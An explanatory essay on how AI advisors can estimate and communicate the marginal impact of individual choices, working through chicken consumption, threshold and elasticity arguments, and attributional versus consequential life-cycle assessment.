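# How AI advisors should estimate and communicate the marginal impact of individual choices

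## What it means for one choice to make a difference

People ask AI assistants whether their own choices matter, such as whether to give up chicken, buy a carbon offset, donate to a charity or send fewer prompts. They want to know the choice's marginal impact, which is the difference that one additional choice makes to an outcome compared with what would otherwise have happened. Economists, environmental accountants and moral philosophers have each worked out parts of how to estimate it, but their methods differ and can give very different answers to the same question.

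Suppose someone in the United States asks an assistant whether giving up chicken for a year would matter. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) projects in *Animal protein continues to be plentiful for U.S. consumers* that 105.6 pounds of chicken will be available per American in 2026, a proxy for what people eat. According to USDA's *Poultry Slaughter 2025 Summary* (2026), federally inspected plants slaughtered 9.58 billion young chickens in 2025 and got 48.0 billion pounds of ready-to-cook meat from them, about 5 pounds a bird. So the average American eats 21 chickens a year, or 24 if the 105.6 pounds excludes what butchers trim away. The arithmetic below uses 21.

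One possible answer is that it barely matters. Twenty-one birds out of 9.58 billion is about one in 450 million.

Another is a carbon footprint, which adds up a food's emissions along its whole supply chain. The European Environment Agency's *Median greenhouse gas emissions* includes land-use change, feed, farming, processing, transport and retail. For a kilogram of poultry, Our World in Data's *Food: greenhouse gas emissions across the supply chain* gives 6.1 kilograms of CO2-equivalent, while its *Greenhouse gas emissions per kilogram of food product* gives 9.87. Both charts use the same study, but the first reports the median and the second the mean, as Our World in Data's *FAQs on the environmental impacts of food* explains. A year of chicken weighs about 48 kilograms, so its footprint is roughly 290 or 470 kilograms of CO2-equivalent, depending on the chart.

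Or the assistant could answer that about 16 fewer chickens will live and die on factory farms. *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) cites an estimate by Norwood and Lusk that, once the market has adjusted, chicken production changes by 76% of the change in demand, and 76% of 21 birds is about 16.

All three figures are calculated correctly. But the share compares one person with a whole country, so it would look tiny whatever that person did. The footprint adds up the emissions from producing the meat this person used to eat, but does not show which of those emissions would stop. Only the figure of 16 birds describes what changes because of the decision, which is what the person asked about.

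Matthew Roling, who teaches at the Kellogg School of Management, makes the same substitution in Kellogg Insight's *Should I Feel Guilty about Using AI* (2025). He reassures individual users by comparing the footprint of an AI query with that of a hamburger, which doesn't tell them how emissions would change if they sent fewer prompts.

### Counterfactual, marginal, average, expected

The marginal impact of a choice is the difference between what happens and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the person had chosen otherwise. Average impact is the total effect divided by the number of units or people that contributed to it, and it can be very different from marginal impact.

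Say five people together rescue 100 others. The average impact is 20 rescues each. If any four of them could have managed the same 100, the fifth person's marginal impact is zero, and that person would have done more good by rescuing 10 people somewhere else. If the rescue fails unless all five turn up, each of them has a marginal impact of 100. The average is 20 either way, so it can't tell anybody whether to come. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, listed this among his five: crediting each member of a group with a share of the total, when what should guide a choice is the difference it makes. (How to divide the credit afterwards is a separate problem.)

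People usually don't know whether their choice will change the outcome, but they can estimate its expected impact by multiplying each possible effect by its probability and adding up the results. *Against Inefficacy Objections* (McMullen and Halteman, 2018) gives the example of a shop that orders chickens in batches of 50. Forty-nine purchases out of 50 change nothing, and the fiftieth triggers an order for 50 birds. A customer who can't see the count has a 1/50 chance of triggering that order, so the expected impact of buying one chicken is 1/50 × 50 = 1 bird ordered.

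The sum comes out so neatly because the customer is equally likely to be anywhere in the batch, which isn't always true. Isaacs and colleagues retell a case from the philosopher Mark Budolfson, in which a man called Richard prints 20,000 cheap T-shirts every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if sales passed 18,000. He prints an average of about 1.3 shirts per sale, but the expected impact of buying one is close to zero because sales never come near the point where he would print more. So the expected impact of a purchase depends on how likely it is to fall on a threshold, not just on whether thresholds exist.

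An expected effect is an average over possible outcomes, so it can be large even when the most likely outcome is no effect. Isaacs and colleagues put the expected effect of buying one chicken above 0.6 birds, but also accept that any one purchase almost certainly (more than 99.9%) changes nothing. If each of 21 purchases in a year has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a difference, there is about a 2% chance that the year's purchases make a difference, and that difference would be hundreds of birds. Sixteen birds is the average over all those possibilities, not a forecast of what one person would see if they could trace the effects of their own purchases.

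### The estimate as a chain

For a purchase, the estimate is a product of three quantities:

expected impact = net change in the person's own behaviour × share of that change that survives other people's responses × effect per unit at the margin

The difference has to be "net" because people who stop doing one thing start doing another. In *Does cutting down on your food consumption lead to a net improvement*, Wilson, Pryce and colleagues (2023) used food diaries from 185,611 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, to compare each person's intake across different days. When people ate 100 grams less chocolate, which holds about 506 kilocalories, their intake for the day fell by only 132 kilocalories, because other food made up nearly three quarters of the difference. When they ate less chicken or fish, their intake of saturated fat went up, which Wilson and colleagues put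 down to fattier replacements. These are correlations between one day's eating and another's, in middle-aged and older volunteers who are healthier than average. They are weak evidence about somebody who resolves to drop a food for a year, but decent evidence against the default assumption that nothing takes the food's place.

Whether giving up chicken helps can depend on what replaces it. Beef emits around five times as much as chicken per kilogram, according to Our World in Data's *What are the trade-offs between animal welfare and the environmental impact of meat?* (2024), but it takes about 200 chickens to yield as much meat as one cow. Someone who replaces 48 kilograms of chicken with the same amount of beef spares 21 birds, but uses about an eighth of a cow and adds more than a tonne to their carbon footprint. If they replace the chicken with tofu instead, no animal is slaughtered for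 the food and its footprint falls by about half. Strictly, each replacement food needs its own chain, with its own market response, and the impact of the choice is the difference between the chain for chicken and the chain for its replacement.

Animal advocates worry about the swap in the other direction, from beef to chicken, because campaigns against red meat might cause it. *Quantifying the Small Body Problem* (Hankings, Thompkins and Troy, 2025), a meta-analysis from Faunalytics and Bryant Research, pooled trials of campaigns to cut animal products and found no overall sign that people moved to chicken or fish. The trials varied so much that the researchers advise taking this result with "a generous pinch of salt". Even a reliable average across campaigns wouldn't reveal much about one person. An assistant can ask what the person plans to eat instead, and because the answer can turn a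 climate benefit into a climate harm, it matters more than extra precision elsewhere in the estimate.

When one person buys less chicken, the price drops slightly and somebody else buys a little more. Norwood and Lusk estimate that 76% of the original reduction remains after this response. Economists call this kind of number a cumulative elasticity factor.

The last quantity converts units into whatever the person cares about. If they care about the number of birds, it is one. If they care about time spent on factory farms, it is about 40 days per bird, the figure Isaacs and colleagues use, so the total is 21 × 0.76 × 40, or roughly 640 days. Climate impact is harder to estimate because the footprint charts' figures of 6.1 and 9.87 kilograms describe the typical or the average kilogram of poultry. The kilogram that farmers stop producing when demand falls may come from a different sort of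 farm, with different feed.

The impact of a project or donation depends on what share of the result would not have happened anyway, which carbon offset auditors call additionality. Imagine a donor who gives a clinic $1,000, enough to treat 50 patients. If there is a 60% chance that someone else would have covered the bill, the donor's expected impact is 0.4 × 50, or 20 patients. The net change in the donor's own behaviour also counts, so if the $1,000 would otherwise have gone to a second clinic, the impact is 20 patients minus whatever that clinic would have done with the money.

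With a chain like this, it is easy to discount the same thing twice. Someone might take the 16 birds, remember that supermarkets waste meat and that managers don't notice one missing sale, and subtract another 90% to be safe. An example from Isaacs and colleagues shows why this is a mistake. In it, shops send changes in their orders to wholesalers by carrier pigeon, and one pigeon in ten arrives. Wholesalers pass the news to farms by skywriting, which also works one time in ten. Every purchase then has a hundredth of the effect it would otherwise have, so anyone who measured how farms respond to the whole market would find a response that was already a hundred times weaker. Norwood and Lusk's figure describes the response of the whole market, so it already includes losses like these. It also includes the price effect, so an assistant that starts from 76% and then subtracts something because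 "others will buy what you don't" has counted those other buyers twice.

### Two ways to get it wrong

Buying a bird at the supermarket can't cause that bird's death, because it was dead before it reached the shelf. The purchase can only affect future orders, and it may not affect those. Telling a shopper "your purchase killed this animal" therefore overstates the causal link. The claim also assumes that every bird bought means another bird raised, and it makes an average effect sound certain. Advocates like the claim because it is vivid, but a shopper who then learns how supermarkets place orders has some reason to distrust the rest of what the advocate said.

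The opposite error is to conclude that one person's choice has no effect. This error has an economic version and a logistical one. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What is the current best estimate of the cumulative...* describes a friend who reasoned that if vegetarians stop buying meat, the price falls, others buy more, and total consumption stays the same. The friend overestimates this effect. Lower prices do bring in other buyers, but they also make farming less profitable, and some producers cut back. Total consumption would stay the same only if producers supplied the same amount at any price.

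In the logistical version, information about a purchase gets lost somewhere between the checkout and the farm. McMullen and Halteman report that many people find this a real obstacle to becoming vegetarian, and it has also persuaded a fair number of philosophers. But extra steps in a supply chain don't by themselves shrink the expected effect. If a shop orders in tens and its wholesaler in thousands, a customer has a 1 in 10 chance of triggering the shop's order, and that order has a 1 in 100 chance of triggering the wholesaler's. The customer therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering an order for 1,000 birds, so the expected effect is still one bird.

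Budolfson replies that real supply chains have slack at every stage, so shoppers are more like Richard's customers than like people buying from a shop that orders in fifties. This is the best argument for zero. Isaacs and colleagues answer that if a million extra purchases scattered across the country lead to 760,000 extra birds, the effects of the purchases, taken one after another, must add up to 760,000, so they can't all be near zero. Someone who insists that their own purchase is unusually ineffective will occasionally be right. For example, a shop employee who knows the ordering policy and this month's sales might be sure that one more pack won't matter. An ordinary customer has no such information, only an intuition that the chance is too small to bother with. Isaacs and colleagues point to psychological research in which people making such judgements round small probabilities down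 to zero.

Some individual choices do make no difference. If a government bought up surplus chicken and destroyed it to keep prices high, even millions of purchases might not change how many birds farmers raise. But that conclusion depends on a fact about the market, not on the buyer being only one person.

For chicken, where the best estimate is 16 birds, saying zero is a larger error than saying 21. An estimate of 21 is about a third too high, which would rarely change anyone's decision, while an estimate of zero removes the reason to consider the choice at all.

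Either mistake does more harm when an AI assistant makes it, because an assistant may give much the same answer to everyone who asks. If a million people who were ready to give up chicken for a year are told that it changes nothing, and so keep eating it, the expected result is about 16 million more birds on factory farms. Few of them could catch the error, because the estimate needed to correct it comes from specialist work on agricultural markets. For some questions, outsiders can't get the numbers. Kellogg Insight notes that AI companies rarely share information about the resources they use, so a person who asks a chatbot about the impact of their own prompts has very little to check the reply against.

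## From a purchase to a change in production

If a shop orders chickens in cases of 25, a customer who skips one chicken without knowing how many have been sold has a 1 in 25 chance of reducing the shop's order by 25. The expected reduction is therefore one chicken.

The philosopher Peter Singer made this argument in 1980, in a passage that Budolfson (2018) quotes and then attacks in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. Singer supposed that each vegetarian might spare ten chickens a year, or that production might fall by 100,000 birds only when another 10,000 people give up meat, so that one vegetarian in 10,000 triggers the whole drop and the rest have no effect. He thought it didn't matter which was true, because a utilitarian should rank a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 100,000 birds equally with the certainty of sparing ten. He admitted that he had no idea what the real numbers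 were. He also attached an important condition, which is that people don't know whether their own decision will trigger the drop.

Shelly Kagan restated the argument in 2011 with a butcher who doesn't want to run out of chickens or end up with rotting ones, and so orders about as many as customers have bought since the last order. There is then some number T for which every Tth purchase triggers an order for T more birds. The value of T doesn't matter, because each purchase has about a 1 in T chance of triggering an order for about T birds, which makes its expected effect about one more bird ordered. Kagan can't tell whether his own purchase will do any harm, or even how likely that is, but he concludes that its expected results are bad.

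### Buffers and waste

Budolfson objects that buyers who don't know how many other people will buy can't conclude that their chance is 1 in T without looking at how the business works. His counterexample is Richard, the T-shirt printer from the previous section. If Richard sold more than 18,000 shirts in a month, he would print 5,000 extra the next month, so by Kagan's reasoning each customer has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts. Given his sales record, though, he almost certainly won't sell more than 18,000 this month, so the real chance is far lower.

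Budolfson grants that the meat trade wastes less than Richard does, but he thinks the size of the waste matters less than its reliability. Wholesalers and supermarkets always have some out-of-date meat, which they sell for dog food or animal feed. He argues that if every stage is sure to have some slack, the chance that one purchase affects a farm's production becomes "nearly infinitesimal". He compares it to the chance of casting the deciding vote when polls reliably put one candidate ahead.

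Budolfson also doubts that farmers would respond even if the signal reached them. Ranchers who own their land tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford to breed and feed, and accept whatever price they get. When times are bad, they may feed the herd less. Ranchers who lease government land fill their grazing permits. So even if one shopper moved the price of cattle by a cent, he expects the effect on herd sizes to be far too small to support Singer's argument.

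He is right that 1 in T does not always hold, and his critics concede this, but they dispute his account of how slack works.

McMullen and Halteman distinguish two kinds of slack. The first runs down as people buy. An egg producer might fill a local warehouse and restock it only when it is nearly empty, but the warehouse then works like a very big case of 25, where each purchase has a smaller chance of triggering a larger order. The second kind stays the same whatever people buy, such as the birds that spoil because tracking every one would cost more than it saved. This waste can't absorb a skipped purchase, because it would have been there either way. Seeing waste also doesn't tell shoppers how close they are to a threshold. A shop that throws away a lot of chicken may have ordered too much and be about to cut its next order, so waste could equally be a sign that a threshold is near.

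Isaacs and colleagues illustrate the constant kind with two imaginary shops. Frugalmart orders exactly as many chickens as it expects to sell next month. ProdigalCo orders a thousand more than it expects to sell, and the surplus is roasted, made into dog food or thrown away. ProdigalCo wastes far more, but when expected sales fall by one chicken, both shops order one fewer.

McMullen and Halteman agree that most farmers absorb a small fall in price and carry on, as economists expect in a competitive industry. Production falls at farms that are barely breaking even. In the US, large poultry companies pay growers under short contracts to raise their birds, and when sales slow, a grower may wait longer for the next flock or lose the contract. A large grower raises an average of 329,000 birds a year, or about 900 a day. If the smallest change a company can make is to deliver a flock one day later,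 a shopper who buys one less chicken has about a 1 in 900 chance of reducing production by 900 birds.

### What a shopper would have to know

The expected effect of a purchase is p × T, where T is the number of birds in one step and p is the chance that the purchase triggers the step. For someone who knows nothing about the count, p is 1/T, so the expected effect is one bird. Suppose T is 25. If a customer learns that the shop has sold 24 birds since its last order, p becomes 1 and the expected effect rises to 25 birds. If the shop has sold only three, p is zero. The average over all 25 positions is still one bird, so knowing the count changes the expected effect of individual purchases without reducing the total. Richard's customers know something stronger, that sales don't reach the threshold in any ordinary month.

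Even the exact count matters less than it seems if the count carries over. Say the shop has sold three birds and the next customer decides not to buy one. The 25th sale then comes one customer later, and so does every order after that. Whether this removes a whole case by the end of the year depends on where the count stands in December, which nobody knows in January. McMullen and Halteman use this point to distinguish shopping from voting, since a vote that doesn't decide one election can't count towards the next. Budolfson rules out carryover in his own example by supposing, if necessary, that the shirts are so thin that unsold ones disintegrate after a month. Chickens spoil even faster, but the count can still carry over because modern shops reorder from their sales records.

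How much would a shopper need to know about the market as a whole? Isaacs and colleagues expect a million extra purchases to add 760,000 birds to production. Spread across the US over a week, those purchases come to fewer than three per supermarket, and each supermarket sells the meat of more than a thousand chickens in that time. It would be strange if the first purchase had almost no effect while later ones, mostly in distant towns, accounted for nearly all of the increase.

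They also have a second argument, which allows the effect to jump around as sales rise. It gives a lower limit:

E₁ ≥ E_N/N − b × t

E₁ is the expected effect of one purchase, E_N/N is the average effect per purchase when people make N extra purchases, and b is the highest value that average could take. The last term, t, is roughly the probability that true national consumption lies within the most likely range of N birds, so it rises as the shopper's estimate becomes more precise. Isaacs and colleagues set N at one million and imagine a shopper who expects Americans to eat 9.6 billion chickens in a year, with a standard deviation of 10 million. Then t is about 0.04 and, with b set at 2, the lower limit is 0.76 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.68 birds.

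A shopper who could forecast the country's chicken consumption more accurately would get a weaker guarantee. If the standard deviation were one million, t would be 0.38 and the lower limit would drop to zero. That would require a forecast accurate to about one part in 10,000, and even then the effect might not be zero.

The formula treats every purchase as interchangeable, so it doesn't cover people with inside knowledge of a particular business. But that knowledge has to be very good to make the effect negligible. The philosopher Andrew Chignell imagines a fast-food chain that orders a million chickens every month as long as it sells between 19.9 and 20 million sandwiches, as it has for ten years. Isaacs and colleagues calculate that buying a chicken's worth of sandwiches there still has an expected effect of more than 0.08 birds. The chain changes its order only if demand is below 995,000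 chickens or above a million. For the expected effect to be below 0.001 birds, a customer would have to be more than 99% sure that demand will be between 996,000 and 999,000.

People sometimes know this much about a single meal. A wedding guest who can see that the caterer has already cooked a hundred portions of chicken has a decent reason to think that eating one won't affect this order, though it might affect the caterer's next one. Hardly anyone knows this much about a year of shopping. For an ordinary shopper, then, buying one chicken has roughly the same expected effect as the average purchase in a large group, though the existence of thresholds doesn't determine how large that average effect is.

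### Other buyers and the price

The case of 25 left out the possibility that if one customer doesn't buy a chicken, somebody else will. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, calls this pre-emption and illustrates it with a story from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A chemist called George is considering a job in chemical weapons research. If he turns it down, another scientist will take it and do the same work, so his refusal changes nothing. Appealing to thresholds can't show that George's refusal makes a difference, because someone will cross the threshold whatever he does.

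When someone buys less chicken, other people buy only part of what that person gave up, because the lower price that leads them to buy more also leads some farms to produce less. The split between these two responses depends on two elasticities. Let s be the supply elasticity, the percentage by which farms increase production when the price rises by 1%. Let d be the demand elasticity, the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, written as a positive number.

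Now say some people give up chicken, which would cut total purchases by x percent if the price didn't move. The price then changes by p percent, where p is negative:

change in production = s × p

change in purchases = −x − d × p

Once the market settles, farms produce what people buy, so the two changes are equal:

s × p = −x − d × p

p = −x / (s + d)

change in production = s × p = −x × s / (s + d)

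The share of the original cut that remains is therefore s / (s + d), called the cumulative elasticity factor. The table shows the effect of a 1% fall in demand when d is 0.7.

| Supply elasticity | Fall in price | Extra purchases by others | Fall in production | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.43% | 1.00% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.83% | 0.58% | 0.42% | 0.42 |
| 1.5 | 0.45% | 0.32% | 0.68% | 0.68 |
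| Infinite | 0 | 0 | 1.00% | 1 |

The top row is the world of the friend in the previous section who thought that total consumption would stay the same.

A shopper whose choice affects the quantity produced must also affect the price, although economists usually treat an individual buyer as too small to do so, as does a commenter on *What is the current best estimate of the cumulative elasticity of chicken?* If a person gives up 21 birds in a market of 9.58 billion, and the supply elasticity is 0.5, the expected fall in price is about two parts in a billion. That is too small for anyone to notice, but it applies to all 9.58 billion birds and leads to about 12 extra purchases, so the net reduction is about 9 birds.

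### The published estimates

There is a fair amount of evidence on d. A commenter on the same forum page cites a 2010 review by Andreyeva and colleagues that averages 23 estimates for US poultry to get 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.92. With a supply elasticity of 1.5, the ends of that interval give factors of 0.77 and 0.62. Holding d at 0.68 and moving the supply elasticity from 0.5 to infinity changes the factor more, from 0.42 to 1, so most of the uncertainty is on the supply side.

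The best-known factors come from *Compassion, by the Pound*, a 2011 book by the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk. *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound* (Tomasik, 2009) lists the full set from a draft of the book. Giving up a pound of a product reduces total consumption by 0.56 pounds for milk, 0.68 for beef, 0.69 for veal, 0.74 for pork and 0.76 for chicken. Giving up one egg reduces the total by 0.91 eggs. Isaacs and colleagues cite the published book for the same chicken figure.

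These numbers are less certain than they look. The draft is 17 years old, and the elasticities it relies on are older. Elasticities also vary widely by place. *Consumer Sensitivity to Pork Prices* (Tonsor and Lusk, 2024) reports demand elasticities for pork loin ranging from 0.76 to 2.38 across 50 US markets. *An Annotated Bibliography of Recent Elasticity and Flexibility Estimates* (Hahn) lists an estimate of 0.94 for chicken, based on US data for 1967 to 1988, which is above the top of the review's interval.

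Other estimates of the chicken factor are much lower. The forum page links to a spreadsheet, used by the research group Animal Charity Evaluators, that gives a range of 0.06 to 0.7, which is wide enough for an advisor to defend very different answers. The group warns that its report falls short of its current standards.

At first sight, Norwood and Lusk's earlier work also suggests a lower figure. *Some Economic Benefits and Costs of Vegetarianism* (Lusk and Norwood, 2009) uses long-run supply elasticities of 0.695 for chicken, 0.817 for beef and 1.555 for pork, derived from a 2007 study by Marsh. Putting the chicken figure into the formula with a demand elasticity of 0.7 gives a factor of 0.50. A factor of 0.76 would require a supply elasticity of about 2.2.

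Much of that gap probably comes from mixing two prices. The supply elasticity measures how production responds to the price producers receive, while the demand elasticity of 0.7 measures how purchases respond to the shop price. Lusk and Norwood report that farmers get about 40% of what shoppers spend on chicken. If the farm price falls by 1% and every other cost stays the same, the shop price falls by only about 0.4%, and purchases rise by 0.7 × 0.4% = 0.28%. Using 0.28 as the demand elasticity at the farm gives a factor of 0.695 / (0.695 + 0.28) = 0.71. This rough correction brings the older figures close to 0.76.

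The same paper's demand equation for chicken has a coefficient of 0.133, which is the percentage change in *price* that goes with a 1% change in quantity. This is the reverse of the elasticity the formula needs, but it is easy to mistake for it. Using 0.133 as the elasticity gives a factor of 0.84, while using its inverse, 7.5, gives 0.08. An AI assistant that takes numbers from papers without checking what they measure could easily report either factor.

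*Examining the Economic Basis of Ethical Vegetarianism* (Tan, 2008), an undergraduate paper at Princeton, took a more direct approach by estimating how US production of chicken and pork responds to consumer spending on each. It found a positive response, which is evidence against a factor of zero. The result is weaker evidence about the size of the factor, because something else, such as the cost of feed, can affect both spending and production.

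All these factors also count pounds of meat, while many people who ask about chicken care about the number of birds, which can change at a different rate. According to Isaacs and colleagues, the US population grew by 19% between 1997 and 2017 and the average American ate 28% more chicken, yet the number of broiler eggs hatched rose by only 16%, from 8.32 to 9.62 billion, because producers were getting more meat from each bird. If producers respond to weaker demand partly by raising smaller birds, a 10% fall in pounds would mean a fall of less than 10% in the number of birds. Most estimates ignore this because they convert pounds into birds at a fixed weight.

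### Is the long-run factor close to one?

*How much does consumption affect production?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that all these factors are too low. It starts from the lowest price at which companies can reliably raise chickens at scale. Producers close barns if the market price stays below that price and build more if it stays above, so over time the market price returns to that level and the industry produces as many chickens as people want at that price. If half of all chicken eaters permanently stopped eating chicken, the industry would eventually shrink by about half and charge about the same price as now. In the formula, s becomes very large and the factor approaches 1.

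McMullen and Halteman reach a similar conclusion, that each chicken bought leads to close to one more chicken produced in the long run. They note that poultry companies can cancel growers' contracts in less than a year, and that the land, labour and equipment have other uses. But they concede in a footnote that long-run supply elasticities are hard to measure and they have no accurate studies of the industry to cite. The LessWrong post contains no data either.

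The main objection is that costs rise as an industry grows. Commenters on that post and on a follow-up, *Misapplied economics and overwrought estimates*, point out that some places are better than others for raising chickens and growing feed. A large industry has to use the worse places too. If it shrinks, it abandons those first, its costs fall, and the price settles a little lower. Other buyers then permanently buy more, which offsets part of the original reduction, so the factor stays below 1.

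The follow-up's defenders reply that costs can also fall as an industry grows, through economies of scale or research. Losing those savings would make chicken more expensive as the industry shrank, which would put the factor above 1. As a test, they ask whether a haircut would cost much more in ten years if everyone had their hair cut twice as often. It probably wouldn't, but haircuts need very little land or water, and chicken feed needs a lot of both. One commenter adds that meat is a huge, mature industry that has had plenty of time to use up the easy savings. This is a good reason to think a factor above 1 is unlikely for chicken.

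*Misapplied economics* also argues that Norwood and Lusk used short-run elasticities. They say the supply of beef and milk responds slowly because it takes time to breed a cow and raise her calf, but that delay shouldn't matter after several years. The criticism has some merit for the book, but it doesn't apply to the 2009 paper, where they set out to use long-run figures and still got 0.695 for chicken.

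In Marsh's equations, production in each period depends partly on production in the period before, and a small error in this carry-over becomes a large error in the long-run elasticity. For illustration, if a price change raises production by 0.2% at first and the carry-over is 0.7, production eventually rises by 0.2 / (1 − 0.7) = 0.67%. With a carry-over of 0.8, it eventually rises by 1%. No one has observed how the industry adjusts to a permanent change when everything else stays the same.

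The price of feed is the best reason to expect a factor somewhat below 1. Livestock and poultry ate almost 58% of the US corn supply in 2004/05, and in Lusk and Norwood's model a 1% fall in the consumption of beef, pork and chicken lowers the price of corn by 1.72%. Cheaper corn makes every remaining chicken cheaper to raise. But barns and contracts adjust quickly, which pushes the factor back toward 1. For someone who gives up chicken permanently, a factor between 0.76 and 1 seems more likely than one below 0.76, though the evidence can't rule out either.

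### Switching between meats

When chicken gets cheaper, some of the extra chicken other people buy replaces beef or pork. According to a summary titled *Lusk and Tonsor, 2016*, demand for ground beef, steak and pork chops responds more to the price of chicken breast than demand for chicken breast responds to their prices. Tonsor and Lusk found that chicken and beef prices have only small effects on pork purchases, so the size of this shift is uncertain. The shift could add slightly to the climate benefit of giving up chicken, but it doesn't spare any chickens.

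Research on meat taxes often concludes that taxing beef leads to more chickens being farmed. The Environmental Law Institute's *A Tax on Meat?* cites an estimate that a 1% rise in the price of beef leads to at least 12 million more US chickens a year, and *Meat taxes are super risky* reports that consumers were likely to replace red meat with chicken or fish in four of nine modelled studies. However, *Zeijmans 2024* summarises a US model in which a carbon tax reduces consumption of beef, pork, chicken and farmed fish alike.

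An advisor shouldn't apply the tax results to a person who gives up beef. A tax raises the price of beef and pushes other people towards chicken, whereas giving up beef lowers its price and draws other people away from chicken. The risk is that the person replaces the beef with chicken. *The case for a comprehensive meat tax* puts a pound of beef at about 1/900 of a cow's life and a pound of poultry at about a fifth of a chicken's. Using Norwood and Lusk's factors of 0.68 for beef and 0.76 for chicken, someone who swaps 50 pounds of beef for 50 pounds of chicken spares about 1/26 of a cow and adds 7.6 chickens.

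People who cut several animal products at once need a different factor, and two effects change it in opposite directions. A commenter on the forum page about chicken argues that single-product factors are too low for these people, because others switch from beef and pork to chicken when only chicken gets cheaper, but have less reason to switch when all meat does. Another commenter notes that feed prices have the opposite effect. In Lusk and Norwood's model, when consumption of all three meats falls by 1%, the price of chicken has to fall by 2.29% before production drops by 1%, because farms are also paying less for corn. Adding up the separate factors for each meat is only a reasonable first guess.

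### A year without chicken

If one person gives up the average American's 21 chickens a year and eats plants instead, the expected reduction depends on the factor:

| Assumption | Factor | Fewer birds |
|---|---|---|
| Supply elasticity of 0.5 | 0.42 | 9 |
| Supply elasticity of 1.5 | 0.68 | 14 |
| Norwood and Lusk's estimate | 0.76 | 16 |
| Flat long-run supply | 1 | 21 |

A reasonable estimate is about 16 birds, with a plausible range of 9 to 21. The range isn't a confidence interval, because nobody has assigned probabilities to the supply elasticities. The low end deserves less weight than the high end because it combines a low supply elasticity with shoppers' full response to the shop price. If the average American eats 24 birds rather than 21, the estimate becomes 18, with a range of 10 to 24.

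How the person spends the money they save barely matters. McMullen and Halteman estimate that spending $100 on a phone bill leads to about 1.6 cents of extra spending on meat and eggs, through the wages the phone company pays. Even with the least favourable estimate they could find, the figure is $3.45.

Whether the person sticks to the plan matters much more. Someone who gives up chicken at home but still eats a third of their usual total in restaurants forgoes 14 birds instead of 21, and the expected reduction falls to about 11, with a range of 6 to 14. That lapse lowers the expected reduction by as many birds as using a factor of 0.76 instead of 1 does.

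## Footprints and consequences: the dispute over life-cycle assessment

If giving up chicken for a year cuts production by 16 birds, or about 36 kilograms of meat, the saving is roughly 220 kilograms of CO2-equivalent using the footprint charts' figure for typical meat, or 360 using their figure for average meat. But the meat that farms stop producing may not be typical or average.

Footprints come from life-cycle assessment (LCA), an accounting of a product's environmental burdens from raw material to disposal. An attributional LCA assigns a product its share of existing burdens, while a consequential LCA estimates how total burdens change because of a decision. Brander, Burrit and Christ (2019), in *Coupling attributional and consequential life cycle assessment*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary market for four versions of the same good:

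| Version | Units supplied | Emissions per unit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 kg |
| B | 10 | 7.5 kg |
| C | 15 | 6 kg |
| D | 10 | 10 kg |

The 45 units cause 315 kilograms of emissions, an average of 7 each. Say a shopper buys one more unit and picks A because it is the cleanest. A's producers are already working at full capacity, so another customer who wanted A has to buy something else, and the extra unit ends up coming from D. The shopper's purchase has an attributional footprint of 5 kilograms, but it raises emissions by 10. (Electricity grids have a similar gap between average and marginal emissions.)

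But nobody can use the consequential figure to work out their share of total emissions, because counting all 45 units at 10 kilograms gives 450 kilograms, which is 135 more than the producers emitted.

### One bushel, four footprints

Even an attributional footprint depends on where analysts draw the boundary and how they treat by-products. One example is corn ethanol, which US refiners blend into gasoline. *Reply to Taheripour et al* (Lark, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) reports that a bushel of corn yields 2.8 gallons of ethanol and about 19 pounds of distillers' grains, which farmers feed to animals. The ethanol contains about 227 megajoules (MJ) of energy. Suppose, for illustration, that growing the bushel emits 6 kilograms of CO2-equivalent and distilling it emits another 9.

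| Method | Grams per MJ of ethanol |
|---|---|
| Count the distillery only | 40 |
| Count the farm and the distillery | 66 |
| Count both, and split the total by weight | 33 |
| Count both, and subtract what the by-product replaces | 57 |

Splitting by weight halves the footprint because the ethanol and the grains weigh about the same. The last row uses substitution, the usual method in consequential LCA. The grains replace a third of a bushel of corn that farmers would otherwise have fed to their animals, which takes 2 kilograms off the footprint.

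That credit depends on what the animals would have eaten. Lark and colleagues assume they would have eaten corn, so each acre of corn grown for ethanol takes two-thirds of an acre out of the food and feed supply. Their critics put the loss at about half an acre, because they think the grains also replace some soybean meal, and soybeans need more land than corn.

The footprint of a fuel made from waste depends mostly on what would otherwise have happened to the waste. Fuel made from manure methane can have a footprint below zero if the farm would otherwise have let the gas escape. If a new law made farms capture the gas anyway, the credit for avoiding those emissions would disappear, even though nothing had changed at the fuel plant. The National Academies' *Current Methods for Life-Cycle Analyses of Low-Carbon Transportation Fuels* (2022), a review by the main US scientific advisory body,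 warns that such scores could change dramatically for this reason.

### The exchange of 2014

Plevin, Delucchi and Creutzig (2013), in *Using Attributional Life Cycle Assessment to Estimate Climate Change Mitigation Benefits*, objected to how people read attributional results. Analysts would find that a biofuel's footprint was some percentage smaller than gasoline's, then suggest that switching to it would cut emissions by that percentage. Plevin and colleagues argued that this doesn't follow, because an attributional LCA doesn't measure the total change a decision causes. They preferred consequential LCA in principle, but conceded that its results depend on the scenario and that even the best study can't give a definitive figure.

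Suh and Yang replied in 2014 that this argument compared an idealised consequential LCA with ordinary attributional ones. Real consequential studies rely on economic models, which may predict badly, and many useful studies don't fit either category. Other critics defended attributional LCA for labelling products and checking compliance with regulations. Plevin and colleagues answered, according to Brander and colleagues, that knowing how uncertain the consequences are is useful to a decision-maker, who should prefer options that turn out well in every plausible scenario.

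Plevin and colleagues have the better argument when someone wants to know what their choice will change, because a footprint doesn't predict that, even if predictions are hard to make. Suh and Yang's warning is still a good reason not to put much trust in any single consequential estimate. The average can also be a fair substitute for the marginal impact when the producers who respond to demand resemble the others, which may be roughly true of chicken farms.

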